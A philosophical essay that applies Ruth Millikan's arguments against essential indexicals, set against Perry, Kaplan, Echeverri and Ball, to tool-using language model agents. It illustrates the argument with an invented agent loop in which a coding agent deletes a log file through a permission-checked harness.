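# Millikan's account of first-person thought applied to tool-using language model agents

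## Indexical thought and the parts of a language model agent

Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference changes with the speaker, the place or the time. Philosophers of language study them because many theories of meaning do not explain them well. Philosophers of mind became interested in them because a person can know all the relevant facts and still do nothing until she realizes that one of them concerns her, the place where she is, or the present moment. Many have concluded that action requires indexical thought, a way of thinking that does in the mind what "I" and "now" do in speech. Ruth Millikan rejected this conclusion in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She argued that thoughts contain no indexicals, and that a thought moves its thinker to act because of the thought's function.

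Her argument may also apply to a kind of software that nobody had built in 1990. A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Engineers now connect these models to programs that carry out the commands the models write, and the combined systems edit code, search the web and delete files. Millikan developed her account for humans and other animals, so any answer to whether such a system must represent itself in order to act is an inference from her theory. That inference starts from the case she was answering and the details of what happens when one of these systems acts.

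### Perry's shopper

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor. He pushed his cart down the aisle on one side of a tall counter and back along the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but he never caught up. Then he realised that he was the shopper he was looking for, so he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

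Perry's beliefs had changed, and the change seems to explain why he stopped, but the new belief is hard to state. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That was true, and the shopper was Perry. He would have expressed his new belief as "I am making a mess", and if we replace "I" with any other term for the same man, the belief no longer explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Perry makes the point with a joke about Charles de Gaulle, who spoke of himself by name. Had Perry said "I came to believe that de Gaulle is making a mess", the explanation would have been just as good, provided that he also believed he was de Gaulle. Perry's own name seems to give a better explanation only because we assume that people know who they are.

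Perry calls an indexical of this kind essential, and he gives two more examples. A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon, but at noon he is still sitting in his office. He gets up when he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. In the other example, a hiker is lost beside a lake in a wilderness he has written a guide to. He knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, but he does not move until he believes that this is Gilmore Lake. Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers with the same guidebook could agree about which of its sentences are true and still disagree about where they are.

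Perry spends most of the paper rejecting possible repairs. The first ties the belief directly to the man himself, without a name or description. Against this, Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees himself in one, takes the reflection for the other shopper, points and says "he is making a mess". This belief is directly about John Perry, but it would make him walk faster rather than stop to fix his own sack. Another repair treats "I am making a mess" as a special sort of proposition, true for one person at one time and false for others. But the other shoppers can also believe that it is true for Perry, and they do not bend down to fix a sack. Requiring the believer to be the person for whom the proposition is true does not help either. The professor could write "My meeting starts now" on his blackboard, believe for hours that the sentence is true for him at noon, and still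 stay in his chair when noon comes. The last repair says that some propositions can only ever be grasped by one person. Perry admits that he has no knock-down argument against these, but he believes in a single common world and sees no need to give it up.

Perry's own solution separates what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. People who notice sugar on a supermarket floor and are ready to say "I am making a mess" each have a belief about a different person, namely themselves. But they share a belief state, which, given ordinary good manners, leads each of them to look in the cart. Other people can also believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only he can believe it by being in that state.

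### Character and content

Perry says in a note that he worked out this solution with the help of a distinction made by the logician David Kaplan. In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1977) calls an expression "indexical" if its referent depends on the context of use and its meaning supplies a rule for finding the referent in that context. For example, "now" refers to a different time at each use, but the rule that links it to the time of use stays the same.

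Sentences with indexicals therefore have two kinds of meaning. The first is content, which is what someone says by uttering the sentence on a given occasion. If one person says "I was insulted yesterday" today, and another says the same words tomorrow, they have said different things about different people and different days, and one of them may be right and the other wrong. The second kind is character, the rule that yields the content once the context is given. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to the speaker or writer of that occurrence of the word. Kaplan represents both as functions:

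- character: contexts → contents
- content: circumstances → truth values (for a whole sentence)

A context supplies a speaker, a time and a place. A circumstance is a way the world is or might have been. In a context where Perry is the speaker, the character of "I am making a mess" gives the content that Perry is making a mess, which is true in the circumstances of the supermarket. If the speaker is instead a tidy shopper, the content is that she is making a mess, which is false in those circumstances. A sentence without indexicals, such as Kaplan's "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", has a fixed character, so its content is the same whoever utters it.

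Even a single inscription can express different contents at different times. Perry (1997), in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, recalls a small blackboard on which his wife wrote "I have gone to the cafeteria". If nobody had wiped it by the next evening, she put it out again, and the same chalk marks conveyed something new.

With these terms it is easier to see what is odd about the supermarket.

| Thinker and words | Content | Next action |
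|---|---|---|
| Perry: "I am making a mess" | Perry is making a mess | Looks in his own cart |
| Perry, at the mirror: "He is making a mess" | Perry is making a mess | Walks faster |
| Another shopper with a torn sack: "I am making a mess" | That other shopper is making a mess | Looks in his own cart |

Perry's two thoughts have the same content but lead to different actions, while Perry and the other shopper have thoughts with different contents but do the same thing. Action therefore seems to vary with a thought's character rather than its content. From this it is easy to conclude that the mind of anyone who acts must contain something with the character of "I", an inner counterpart of the pronoun, and that without it her beliefs about herself would affect her behaviour no more than her beliefs about a stranger.

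Perry has since denied that he took this step. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) describes an office worker, Jane, who tells her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting starts at noon, then looks at her watch and runs off saying that it starts now. He writes that the word "now" was essential to explain her departure to Fred. He did not mean that Jane needed a mental "now" to run. Similarly, when a waiter puts a full mug of beer in front of Perry, he sees that there is beer within his reach and reaches for it without using an inner word for himself. In Perry's view, Millikan misread him, and so did Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who attacked the essential indexical in a 2013 book.

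The 1979 paper supports him up to a point. It uses indexical sentences to sort belief states into kinds, which does not require that those sentences, or anything like them, occur in the states. But the same paper says that locating beliefs "seem essentially indexical", and a reader could reasonably take that as a remark about what is in the head. The stronger claim, that nothing can act without an inner "I", has plenty of supporters even if he never made it. It matters for software because, if it is true, language model agents either have an inner "I" or do not really act.

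### One cycle of an agent

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that builds the model's input text, processes its output, calls external tools and tracks the state of the task. Industry usage is looser. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding software, Michael Bolin (2026) refers to the harness alone as "our agent". The textbook's usage is more convenient here because it gives the model, the harness and the agent separate names. The agent is the model and the harness running together on a task.

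The basic pattern dates from *ReAct* (2022), in which Shunyu Yao and colleagues prompted a language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. They added the result of each action to the text before the next step. Current systems keep that alternation and give it a stricter format.

In an invented but typical case, a coding agent runs in a container, a closed-off software environment with its own file system. A user types, "Remove the old log file in /app/logs."

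The harness first assembles a text for the model. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, this text includes general instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a message about which folders the agent may write to, and a short message that gives the current working directory and the type of shell (the program that runs typed commands). The user's request comes last. Each item is labeled by role as "system", "developer", "user" or "assistant", and the "assistant" label marks the model's own earlier messages. The transcript is the record of instructions, model outputs and tool results.

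The model takes in the transcript and produces more text. In the log-file case its first output is a request to list the contents of the folder. The harness runs the listing, and the result shows two files, one from 2025 and one from 2026. The model's next output contains this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_02",
  "name": "bash",
  "input": {
    "command": "rm /app/logs/build-2025.log"
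  }
}
```

This is a tool call, which is structured output that names an operation and its arguments. The layout follows Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the company's instructions for letting its Claude models use the bash shell. The "type" field marks the block as a tool call, and the "id" labels this particular call so that the harness can later match a result to it. The "name" selects the tool. The command consists of "rm", the standard Unix instruction for deleting a file, and the file's location. The call has no field for who is making it, and it contains no pronoun or name for the agent.

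So far nothing has happened to the file. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The harness has to find the tool call in the model's output, extract the arguments, and check whether the call may run. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the harness behind the coding product Claude Code, describes rules that approve some tools automatically and block others. A developer can write a rule that covers only commands beginning in a certain way. Other calls can wait for a person's approval. If the harness refuses a call, it returns a rejection message in place of the result, and the model typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

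If the rules allow the deletion, the harness passes the command to a shell process in the container, and the shell deletes the file. In Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the model chooses the command, and the application around it handles everything else, including the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks. For some other tools, such as web search, the model's provider can run the operation on its own servers, but the model still only writes the request.

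Last, the harness appends the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model. The "rm" command prints nothing when it succeeds, so here the result is empty. Bolin points out that in Codex the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, with the call and its output added at the end. Each request carries everything the model needs, because Codex does not rely on the server to store the conversation. The server may reuse stored computation for the unchanged text, which reduces the computation needed to process it again. When the transcript grows too long for the model's input limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items that stands in for the conversation so far. The shell keeps its state between commands, and a file created by one command is available to the next. The state that persists between steps is therefore partly in the transcript and partly in the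 container.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, such as "I removed the old log file, build-2025.log." The harness shows this message to the user, and the turn ends.

By Kaplan's rule, the "I" in that message refers to the speaker or writer, whichever part of the agent that may be. The file was already gone by then, and the text that led to its removal contained no "I". The same text would work equally well in other containers, deleting whichever file was at that location in each, much as the same chalk marks served Perry's wife on different evenings. Perry makes a similar point about bodily action. The movements by which he drinks a beer would let anyone with arms and lips drink the beer in front of them, and the movements don't need to include a reference to the drinker. He does not extend the point to programs, but it seems to apply to shell commands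 too.

This does not settle whether anything in this cycle has to represent the agent as itself, because the command was only the final product. The transcript also held the role labels and the message about the working directory, and that message looks much like what the lost hiker was missing. A defender of indexical thought could say that, to write anything useful, the model first had to treat the request as addressed to it and the container as the place where its own commands would take effect, and that this amounts to an inner "I" and "here" whether or not the words appear. But the harness runs any well-formed and permitted call without checking whether something inside the model stands for the agent. Whether the harness is the consumer of the model's tool calls, in Millikan's sense, depends on what her theory requires of a consumer.

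## Millikan's argument that thoughts contain no indexicals

Millikan accepts much of what Perry's cases seem to show. She agrees that people must think of themselves in a special way to act on what they know about themselves, and that an ordinary name or description is not enough. But she denies that this way of thinking works the way the word "I" does.

Millikan later expanded *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), and the new version appeared in a collection as *The myth of mental indexicals* (2001). In the original she allowed that perception might contain indexicals, but in the expanded version she no longer allows this.

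The view Millikan opposes gets much of its appeal from the image of a pointing finger. A finger points from where we are to an object, so anyone who follows it knows which way to go. If "I", "here" and "this" had mental counterparts, those thoughts would point in the same way and so guide action. Millikan begins her reply by distinguishing two relations that this image conflates.

### Reference and orientation

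A token of an indexical is a particular occurrence of it in speech or writing. To be a token's referent, something must bear a certain relation to the token, which Millikan calls the adapting relation. For "I", the relation is having produced the token; for "you", being the person addressed; and for "here", being a place near where the token originated. An indexical's character, in Kaplan's sense, picks out whatever in the context bears this relation to the token.

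The reader of an indexical also has a relation of her own to the token. She may be holding it in her hand or hearing it from across a room. If the indexical is going to help her act on its referent, the two relations have to combine:

- reader's relation to the token + token's relation to its referent → reader's relation to the referent

Millikan compares this to adding vectors, and argues that the sum is often useless. Suppose an undated postcard signed by Alvin arrives from Barcelona, reading "I am leaving for a few days in Rome." The reader knows how Alvin is related to the word "I", because he wrote it. She also knows how she is related to it, because she is holding the card. She can't work out from these facts where Alvin is now or how to reach him.

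Putting the token inside the reader's head does not help. Suppose thoughts of Iris Murdoch were indexicals that referred to whoever received that name at the original christening. Millikan does not recommend this theory, but even if it were true of a thinker who understood it perfectly, that thinker would still not know how to do anything to or for Murdoch.

Millikan's argument also covers perception, which looks like a better case for her opponents because one popular theory treats a percept as a mental indexical that refers to its cause. Suppose someone looks at an object through a set of trick mirrors. The object causes a percept in her, and she does see the object, but she sees it in the wrong place and would reach for the wrong spot. In normal conditions she reaches correctly because the percept shows the object's direction and distance, and varies as they vary. This is a further fact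 about the percept that doesn't follow from what caused it. Millikan later came to doubt that the cause settles even what a percept is about. If someone sees Aunt Alice in the distance and takes her for Aunt Nellie, Alice causes the percept but the percept presents Nellie.

The converse also fails, because most of the relations an agent has to take into account do not fix the referent of any indexical. She has to judge how heavy a thing is relative to her strength, and how far away it is relative to how far she can reach, jump or shout. Sometimes she does not need to perceive anything. A prisoner who is told that the trigger for the cell door is under his left index finger only needs to know how to press down with that finger.

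These examples show that indexicality does not in general orient anyone for action, but they do not rule out that some indexicals do. An inner "I" is the most likely exception. Its adapting relation would presumably hold between a thought and its thinker, who is also the one who uses the thought. Together, these two relations make the user of the thought identical with the person it refers to. This kind of identity is what Perry had failed to notice when he did not realize that he was the messy shopper. Millikan replies that even where an adapting relation happens to matter for action, conveying it is not part of an indexical's function, and much of her case depends on this reply.

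### What the reader must already know

An indexical helps only someone who can identify its referent in some other way. A reader cannot learn from the word "I" alone who wrote it, which is why Alvin had to sign his card. A shout of "here" in the dark is useless to someone who is deaf in one ear and cannot tell where sounds come from. Even a pointing finger helps only people who can see what it points at or at least keep track of its direction.

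Millikan presses the point against Perry with another postcard, which reads "I am having a good time now" and has an illegible postmark, return address and signature. Perry had written in 1988 that the card is true if whoever wrote it was having a good time when writing it. Millikan thinks this describes how to find out what the card means without stating its meaning. By the same reasoning, "John has brown hair" would be true if whichever John the speaker had in mind had brown hair, and nobody would accept that as the content of the sentence. The card was about a particular person on a particular day, but the reader can't tell which person or which day. She can still infer that somebody was enjoying himself, just as she could infer from footprints that somebody had walked on the sand, but the writer did not send the card to tell her that.

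A sign could represent its own relation to the world. Millikan says that such a sign would be self-referential and that the relation would be part of its content. The sign might be very useful for action, but it would not be an indexical, because context supplies an indexical's referent and the indexical does not represent that context.

Millikan does not apply this to Perry's supermarket example, but the consequence seems clear. If Perry had an inner "I" that worked like the public word, he would have to know that he was its referent before he could understand it. He would already have to think of that referent as himself, so the inner "I" could not explain, as it was supposed to, how he came to think of the messy shopper as himself.

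Someone could reply that people don't need to understand their own thoughts the way they understand a postcard. Millikan agrees and bases her main argument on this point.

### The context test

Millikan asks how a thinker keeps track of what her thoughts are about. In her sense, identifying the referent of a thought means knowing which other thoughts share it, so that they can be used together in an inference. Someone who thinks that Alvin is tired and that Alvin is in Rome can conclude that someone in Rome is tired. "Alvin" is the middle term, which links the two premises. Someone who thinks that Cicero was an orator and that Tully was a consul cannot conclude that some consul was an orator unless she knows that the two names belong to one man.

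A thinker can pair two tokens of a name simply because they are of the same type, but doing this with a spoken indexical would be a mistake. If a listener hears one voice say "I am tired" and another say "I am in Rome", she has to find out who is speaking each time before she puts the two together. Millikan bases a test on this difference. A mental term is indexical only if the thinker normally uses the context of each token to find out which other terms share its referent, and this works because the referent bears the adapting relation to that token.

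Some signs in software pass a comparable test. In the log-file case, the agent's command used the full path, `/app/logs/build-2025.log`. Had the command been `rm ./build-2025.log`, the dot would have stood for whichever folder was current when it ran. Two commands with the same dot can concern different folders, so a program that compares them has to look up the current folder for each, and a later reader can't tell from the dot which folder it was.

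Millikan argues that her inner term for herself, which she writes "@RM", works like a name rather than an indexical. Every @RM in her head refers to her. When she combines a thought that @RM is hungry with a thought that @RM is near the kitchen, she pairs the two @RMs because they are of the same type, without first establishing who had each thought.

The philosopher Michael Devitt had written that the reference of a mental "I" depends on whose head it is in. Millikan asks what this would mean for the person whose head it is. If @RM belongs to her own private system of representation, then context could matter only if a token of it could appear in someone else's head. She would also have to check whose head it was in before she knew what it meant, which nobody does.

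Millikan argues that even if all people thought in one universal mental language, and each referred to himself or herself with the same inner word, that word could be an indexical for an outside observer without being one in the thinkers' own language. Tokens of the word would refer to different people in different heads. God, or a machine that read brains, might therefore have to note whose head a token was in before assigning it a referent, but the thinkers themselves never would. She compares the brain reader to someone who looks at a chameleon's back to learn what color it has been sitting on. The observer can read the color as a description, but it has no descriptive meaning for the chameleon.

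### The active self-name

In 1990 Millikan proposed that a person thinks of herself under a special name, which Millikan calls the "active self name". Its meaning, like that of a Millian name (after John Stuart Mill), is just its referent. It is special because of its connection with the thinker's abilities. Millikan's own active self name, @RM, names a person she knows how to move directly. She might have other names or descriptions for the same person without recognizing that they refer to that person, and those would not have this connection.

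Suppose Millikan learns that an approaching bear endangers the person sitting in Bruno's favorite berry patch. She can't use this knowledge until she realizes that the person is @RM. Then she can, because she knows how to make @RM run.

The same account covers Perry's supermarket case. If we write "@JP" for Perry's active self-name, the belief he could state only as "I am John Perry" becomes "@JP is John Perry". This is an identity between two names, like "Cicero is Tully". The belief changes what he does because "@JP" is connected to his ability to stop the cart and pick up the sack.

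In a note, Millikan separates abilities from mere causal dispositions on the ground that abilities express biological purposes. A thought that regularly sets off a movement would therefore not count as an active self-name on that basis alone. This partly answers the worry that she has only relabeled the problem, since "connected to the ability to act" could otherwise describe almost anything. But Millikan does not explain in the 1990 paper how a name becomes active, and in the revised text she suspects that the name view is itself wrong, because people's intentions do not usually represent the people who have them.

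Neil Hamilton Fairley (2021), in *De Se Attitudes and Computation*, objects that a name can fail to refer, and that people can forget whose name it is, while a thought about oneself as oneself seems unable to pick out the wrong person or no one. This difference is real, but it does not seem fatal to Millikan's proposal, because a name that exists only as part of a thinker's control over her own actions will have a bearer whenever she uses it. Hamilton Fairley himself reports a reviewer's suggestion that some special names might be guaranteed to refer.

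Another objection is that if the inner term is only a name, it is odd that the indexical "I" expresses it so much better than the thinker's public name does. Millikan answers that to say anything is to put words in the mouth of the body one controls. A speaker who knows English, and knows which body that is, also knows that any "I" she utters will refer to its controller. *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* (2023) defends her position at greater length against the philosopher Morgan, who argues that "I" expresses first-person thoughts directly because the thoughts and the word follow the same sort of rule. The paper replies that a competent user of "I" has to accept that she is the speaker because of what the word means and because she knows she is speaking. This would be true whether her inner term picked her out as a name or as an indexical, so it is not evidence for either.

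### Whether an indexical has to shift

Santiago Echeverri, in *Putting I-Thoughts to Work*, gives the most direct reply to the context test. He thinks a rule fixes the reference of a person's concept of herself: a token of *I* in a thinking stands for the subject of that thinking. The mental name *Santiago* instead follows a Millian rule, which assigns Santiago to the whole type rather than to each token separately, whatever he is doing.

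Echeverri's *I* always refers to Echeverri. Some philosophers have concluded that it must therefore be a name, but he argues that this does not follow. A term is indexical if its tokens get their reference through a relation to their context, whether or not the reference changes from one context to another. Such change is good evidence that a term is indexical, but a term can be indexical without it, for example if each thinker is only ever in contexts that yield the same referent.

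Echeverri also argues that the self-concept's reference does vary. If a concept is defined by its reference rule, then he and Millikan share the concept *I*, and its tokens refer to him when he thinks them and to her when she does. The reference seems constant only because each thinker can produce only their own tokens. He adds that if everyone had a private self-name instead, no two people would share a self-concept, and psychologists would find it hard to generalize about everyone who thinks "I am in danger".

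Millikan already considers a shared concept in her discussion of a universal mental language, and replies that no thinker has to consult the context to use it. Echeverri accepts this but thinks she requires too much of an indexical. Psychologists say that people and animals have mental maps, and this is accepted even though no one in the head compares marks with landmarks, as a person does with a paper map. A mental map is a map because it preserves spatial relations in the environment. Echeverri argues that, by the same standard, a mental indexical needs only a referent that depends on a relation to the token, so it doesn't need an interpreter.

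The comparison with maps is strong, and Millikan can't easily reject it, because she often compares mental representations to maps herself. It shows that her test is one reasonable way to extend the word "indexical" from speech to thought, and that Echeverri's is another. But Echeverri's also has a drawback, because it makes indexicality something that an observer could discover by comparing thinkers but that may have no effect on how any one of them thinks.

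The full path in the log-file case, which refers to a different file in each container, has the same double character, although neither Millikan nor Echeverri discusses file paths. An observer who compared containers could write a rule that the path refers to the file at that location in whichever container the command runs. That comes close to Echeverri's definition of an indexical. But a shell doesn't have to find out which container it is in before it uses the path, so by Millikan's test the path is not an indexical, though the shell does the same thing under both descriptions.

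*Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* separates two conclusions one might draw from Millikan's point about interpretation. The stronger is that thoughts cannot be indexical, because nobody interprets them in a context. The weaker is that we have no reason to call them indexical until someone shows what the label explains. One cannot show this just by saying that an indexical rule explains why the self-concept refers to its thinker while a Millian rule only states that it does. Both rules assign the referent, and we can ask why either one holds of that concept.

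Echeverri's reply seems to defeat the stronger conclusion but not the weaker one. His separate argument against the weaker one is that only an indexical rule properly explains how people combine information about themselves from different sources.

### Ball's argument from computation

In *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?*, Derek Ball argues that if thinking is computation over mental representations, there can be no indexical thoughts of the kind that would explain Perry's cases. His conclusion is close to Millikan's, but he doesn't rely on claims about interpreters.

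Ball starts with how a reasoning mechanism carries out the simplest inference. It takes a representation X and another of the form "if X then Y", and produces Y. It can do this reliably only if it registers that the X in one premise is of the same type as the X in the other. Ball derives from this what he calls the Type Sensitivity Constraint, which requires some way of sorting mental representations into types such that representations with different contents always belong to different types, and the reasoning mechanisms respond to sameness and difference of type.

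Suppose there is a mental "now" whose tokens refer to different times. If the mechanism treats all the tokens as one type, it will infer from "now it is 2:00" and "now it is 3:00" that some time is both 2:00 and 3:00. Similarly, with a mental "that", it would infer from "that is a cat" and "that is a dog" that something is both a cat and a dog. People don't tend to reason this way. If instead the tokens are of different types, we have no more reason to group them as one indexical than to treat "Anna", "Bill" and "Carla" as one indexical that keeps changing its referent.

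A defender of mental indexicals could stamp each "now" with its time, so that the mechanism combines only thoughts with matching stamps. Ball replies that "now (2:00)" is just a name for 2:00. The defender could instead group the tokens by what they do, as Perry grouped the belief states of everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess". Ball doubts that such thoughts have a common function. An intelligent coral that can hardly move might think that it is hungry, but its thought would have very few of the effects that ours has. He also imagines a creature with a parasite whose movements feel like hunger. The creature judges that the parasite is hungry, and eats. This judgment does much of what "I am hungry" does in us, but it is about the parasite.

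The parasite is a useful test of Millikan's account, since she too explains self-thought by what it does, and her account seems to pass. An active self-name is a name for someone the thinker knows how to move when thinking of them by that name. The creature's thought about the parasite makes the creature eat, but it doesn't give the creature direct control over what the parasite does.

Ball's argument about "now" does not extend to "I", because, as he admits, one person's "I" never changes its referent in the middle of an inference, so an indexical "I" would not cause errors. He replies that Perry's cases work just as well with "now" as with "I", and that it would be strange if indexicality explained one and not the other. He also sees no reason to think that one person's thoughts about herself follow the same semantic rule as another person's. These considerations of simplicity are weaker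 than his argument about "now". Millikan's argument, by contrast, is strongest for "I", because that is the term for which a thinker most clearly never consults the context.

Ball says little about Millikan directly. In an early footnote, he lists her with Robert Stalnaker among the few notable dissenters from the consensus. In a note near the end, he credits her with developing a view he has just mentioned, apparently that Perry's cases are no different from ordinary puzzles about two names for one thing.

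The paper is a draft, and Hamilton Fairley doubts that Ball fully endorses its argument. Hamilton Fairley avoids its conclusion by denying that all thinking is computation and holding that some other part of the mind assigns reference. That reply is not available for a conventional program such as a harness. But the argument may not apply to language models, because both writers have in mind mechanisms that work on symbols of fixed types, and it is not clear that a trained network contains any.

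In a later article, *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files* (2014), Ball is more cautious. He describes a computer that stores facts about different times and creates a new file at each tick of its clock, labelled with a number from a counter. Facts about the present go into the file with the highest number. When a user asks for the temperature "now", the computer looks in that file. Ball argues that such a system could keep track of the present with names alone. But he concedes that we could also describe its newest file as a "now" file that turns into a name at the next tick, and that it is very hard to find a case where the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Like Millikan's active self-name, the highest-numbered file has the form of an ordinary name and a special role in the system.

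Millikan explains "now" differently. On a cross-stitch pattern drawn to full scale, one centimeter represents one centimeter, and nobody would call the pattern indexical. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail to signal danger, the time of the splash represents the time of the danger. Likewise, she argues, when the absent-minded professor thinks that the meeting is now, the time of his thought represents the time of the meeting. He does not have to find out when he is thinking it. If he thinks "the meeting is now" again an hour later, he has a different thought, just as a mapmaker who moves the dot for Chicago has made a different map.

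This works well for a thought that the professor uses at once and then drops, but some thoughts about the present last. Ball's example is a person who believes all winter that now is the winter of our discontent. If the professor stored the thought that the meeting is now and came back to it an hour later, he would have to know when he had formed it, or he would set off for a meeting that was already over. The time he formed it is part of the thought's context, and by Millikan's own test, having to consult that context would make the stored thought indexical. To avoid this, he would have to replace it with something that carries a date. According to *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism*, Millikan returned in 2012 to a more favorable view of mental counterparts for "here" and "now".

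## How an action can be the agent's own without a term for the agent

An active self-name is still a term for the thinker. In the expanded version of *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan explains how such a name could be active, then doubts that ordinary intentions contain one. An intention guides only the person who has it, so it doesn't need a part that identifies her. If this is right, people can act on their own behalf without any inner term for themselves, indexical or not.

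### Representations that describe and direct

The explanation uses pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once and are named after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Millikan (1995) introduces them in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. A shopping list is directive, so if the bag doesn't match it, the shopper has put the wrong things in the bag. An inventory of the same bag is descriptive, so a mismatch means the inventory is wrong.

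Her simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. Millikan assumes that natural selection has kept the call because it brings the chicks to the food. Bringing them there is therefore its proper function, roughly the effect that explains why calls of this type still exist. So the call directs the chicks to come and eat. It also represents that there is food where the hen is calling, because coming to the call only gets the chicks fed if there is food there.

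The hen's call is more primitive than a description joined to an instruction. The chick goes where the hen has found food without first forming a belief about food, consulting its desire to eat and working out what to do. An animal that stored facts and goals separately would have to combine them before using either, and Millikan thinks this takes more advanced machinery. She puts the honeybee's dance in the same class as the hen's call. There is evidence that the dance first makes other bees mark the nectar on an inner map, but she still counts the dance as pushmi-pullyu if all they ever do with the mark is fly to the nectar.

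Millikan suggests that human intentions also belong to this class. An intention is directive because its job is to bring about the intended action. It also seems to be descriptive, since plausibly nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that she will do it. Someone who intends to see the dentist at three needs to know where she will be at three when she plans the rest of her day. Millikan's explanation is that her intention already represents this, so it would be wasteful for her brain to make a second copy. Unlike the hen's call, which represents that there is food and directs the chicks to come, an intention directs the same action that it predicts.

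The claim about belief is open to dispute. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies, though he isn't confident that he is succeeding. Millikan's proposal is compatible with this example, because she treats the double role of intentions as a biological fact rather than part of the meaning of the word "intention", and she allows that things often fail to perform their proper functions. The eyeblink reflex, for example, may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. But the evidence for the proposal is thin. She cites Marc Jeannerod's work, which suggests that imagining a movement and making it use part of the same brain area, but imagining a movement is not the same as expecting to make it.

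Millikan considers the idea that, if intentions are pushmi-pullyu representations, an active self-name could simply be the name a person has for herself in her intentions. She says this is not quite right, because people who talk to themselves often leave out any word for themselves, as in "And now to bed."

### What the bee dance leaves out

To act on things, people have to know where those things are in relation to themselves, and Millikan holds that perception represents this. She asks how perception can represent a relation to the perceiver if no part of it stands for the perceiver, and she draws her answer from the bee dance.

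Karl von Frisch decoded the honeybee's waggle dance in the 1940s. A forager returns to the dark hive and runs in a straight line on the vertical comb, waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, as seen from the hive. If she runs straight up, the food lies in the direction of the sun, and if she runs 40 degrees to the right of vertical, the bees that follow her dance should fly 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The farther away the food is, the longer each run lasts.

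The angle and duration of the run in a bee's dance vary with the location of the food. Millikan argues that nothing in the dance stands for the hive, the sun or the nectar, because no part of it could be varied or replaced to represent something else instead. A bee can't alter her dance to show the direction of nectar relative to the moon, or the direction of danger relative to the sun.

The vertical line on the comb corresponds to the direction of the sun without standing for it, because gravity determines which way is vertical and the bee has no other line she could use to indicate the moon. The vertical works like the convention that north is at the top of a map, which the mapmaker doesn't have to print.

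Yet whether a dance is correct depends on the hive and the sun. Suppose that bees in two hives a mile apart perform identical dances at the same moment. The followers from one hive arrive at a field of clover, and those from the other arrive at a parking lot, so the same movements were correct in one hive and wrong in the other. A dance that is correct in the morning would also be wrong if a bee repeated it at the same angle in the afternoon, because the sun would have moved.

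### Seeing a church and closing a door

Millikan applies the same reasoning to someone walking toward a church at the end of a square. If the church were farther to the left, or nearer, it would look different to her, and she would walk differently. She doesn't have to see any part of herself to do this. Her view shows where the church is in relation to her. She can imagine the view from across the square, but no part of her own view could be replaced to show where the church is in relation to someone there.

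We see from a particular place, but it doesn't follow that visual experience contains a symbol for that place. Robert Briscoe describes a theory by Christopher Peacocke in which the content of a visual experience assigns surfaces, textures and colors to points in a three-dimensional coordinate system whose axes start at the center of the perceiver's chest. To state when an experience is correct, a philosopher has to place the origin somewhere, but the experience itself may contain no symbol for the chest, just as the dance contains no symbol for the hive.

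Miguel Ángel Sebastián (2022) raises a more serious problem in *Conscious Perception in Favour of Essential Indexicality*. In his example, John and Berit are in different places and hear qualitatively identical sounds coming from their left. If Berit's experience represents the sound as being to the left of Berit, and John's represents it as being to the left of John, their contents differ even though the experiences are alike. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever accept this and say that the two share only the way each is related to a different content. Sebastián argues that experiences with the same conscious character can share a content, and that this content must then be indexical in a special, perspectival way.

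Millikan's account suggests another explanation, though she doesn't discuss this case. John's and Berit's percepts could have the same form and lead each of them to turn left, while John's is correct or incorrect depending on where his head is, and Berit's depending on where hers is. This explanation is incompatible with Sebastián's assumption that what an experience is like determines what it represents. Many theories of perception share that assumption, but Millikan doesn't seem to need it, since she derives content from function.

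Her example from language is "Close the door, please", written on a note that one person hands to another. If the writer replaces "close" with "open", or "door" with "window", the recipient has to do something else. But the sentence has no word the writer could replace to direct it at a third person. The recipient is the one who should act simply because she received it.

This case is less clear than the dance, because English can name the person who should act. The writer could have written "Anna, close the door", and many linguists think that imperatives have an unspoken subject "you", which would explain why we say "behave yourself" and not "behave himself". One of Millikan's examples of a pushmi-pullyu sentence is the order "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp", whose function is to give the hearer an intention without any decision in between. A spoken order can reach several people,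 so it helps to say whom it is for. A person's intentions are not designed to guide anyone else, so they don't need a term for who should act.

### Unarticulated constituents

Perry reached a similar view before Millikan published her first essay on the subject. In "Thought without Representation" (1986), he describes his son looking out of the window on a rainy morning in Palo Alto and saying "It is raining." The statement is true only if it is raining in Palo Alto, but no word in it stands for the city. Perry calls Palo Alto an unarticulated constituent of what his son said.

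Perry also imagines the people of a small place called Z-land, who never travel and never talk to outsiders. When one of them says "It is raining", the others close their windows and take umbrellas. They have no name for Z-land and don't need one, because they never have to deal with the weather anywhere else. Perry says such talk "concerns" Z-land, and his readers disagree about whether it is also about Z-land.

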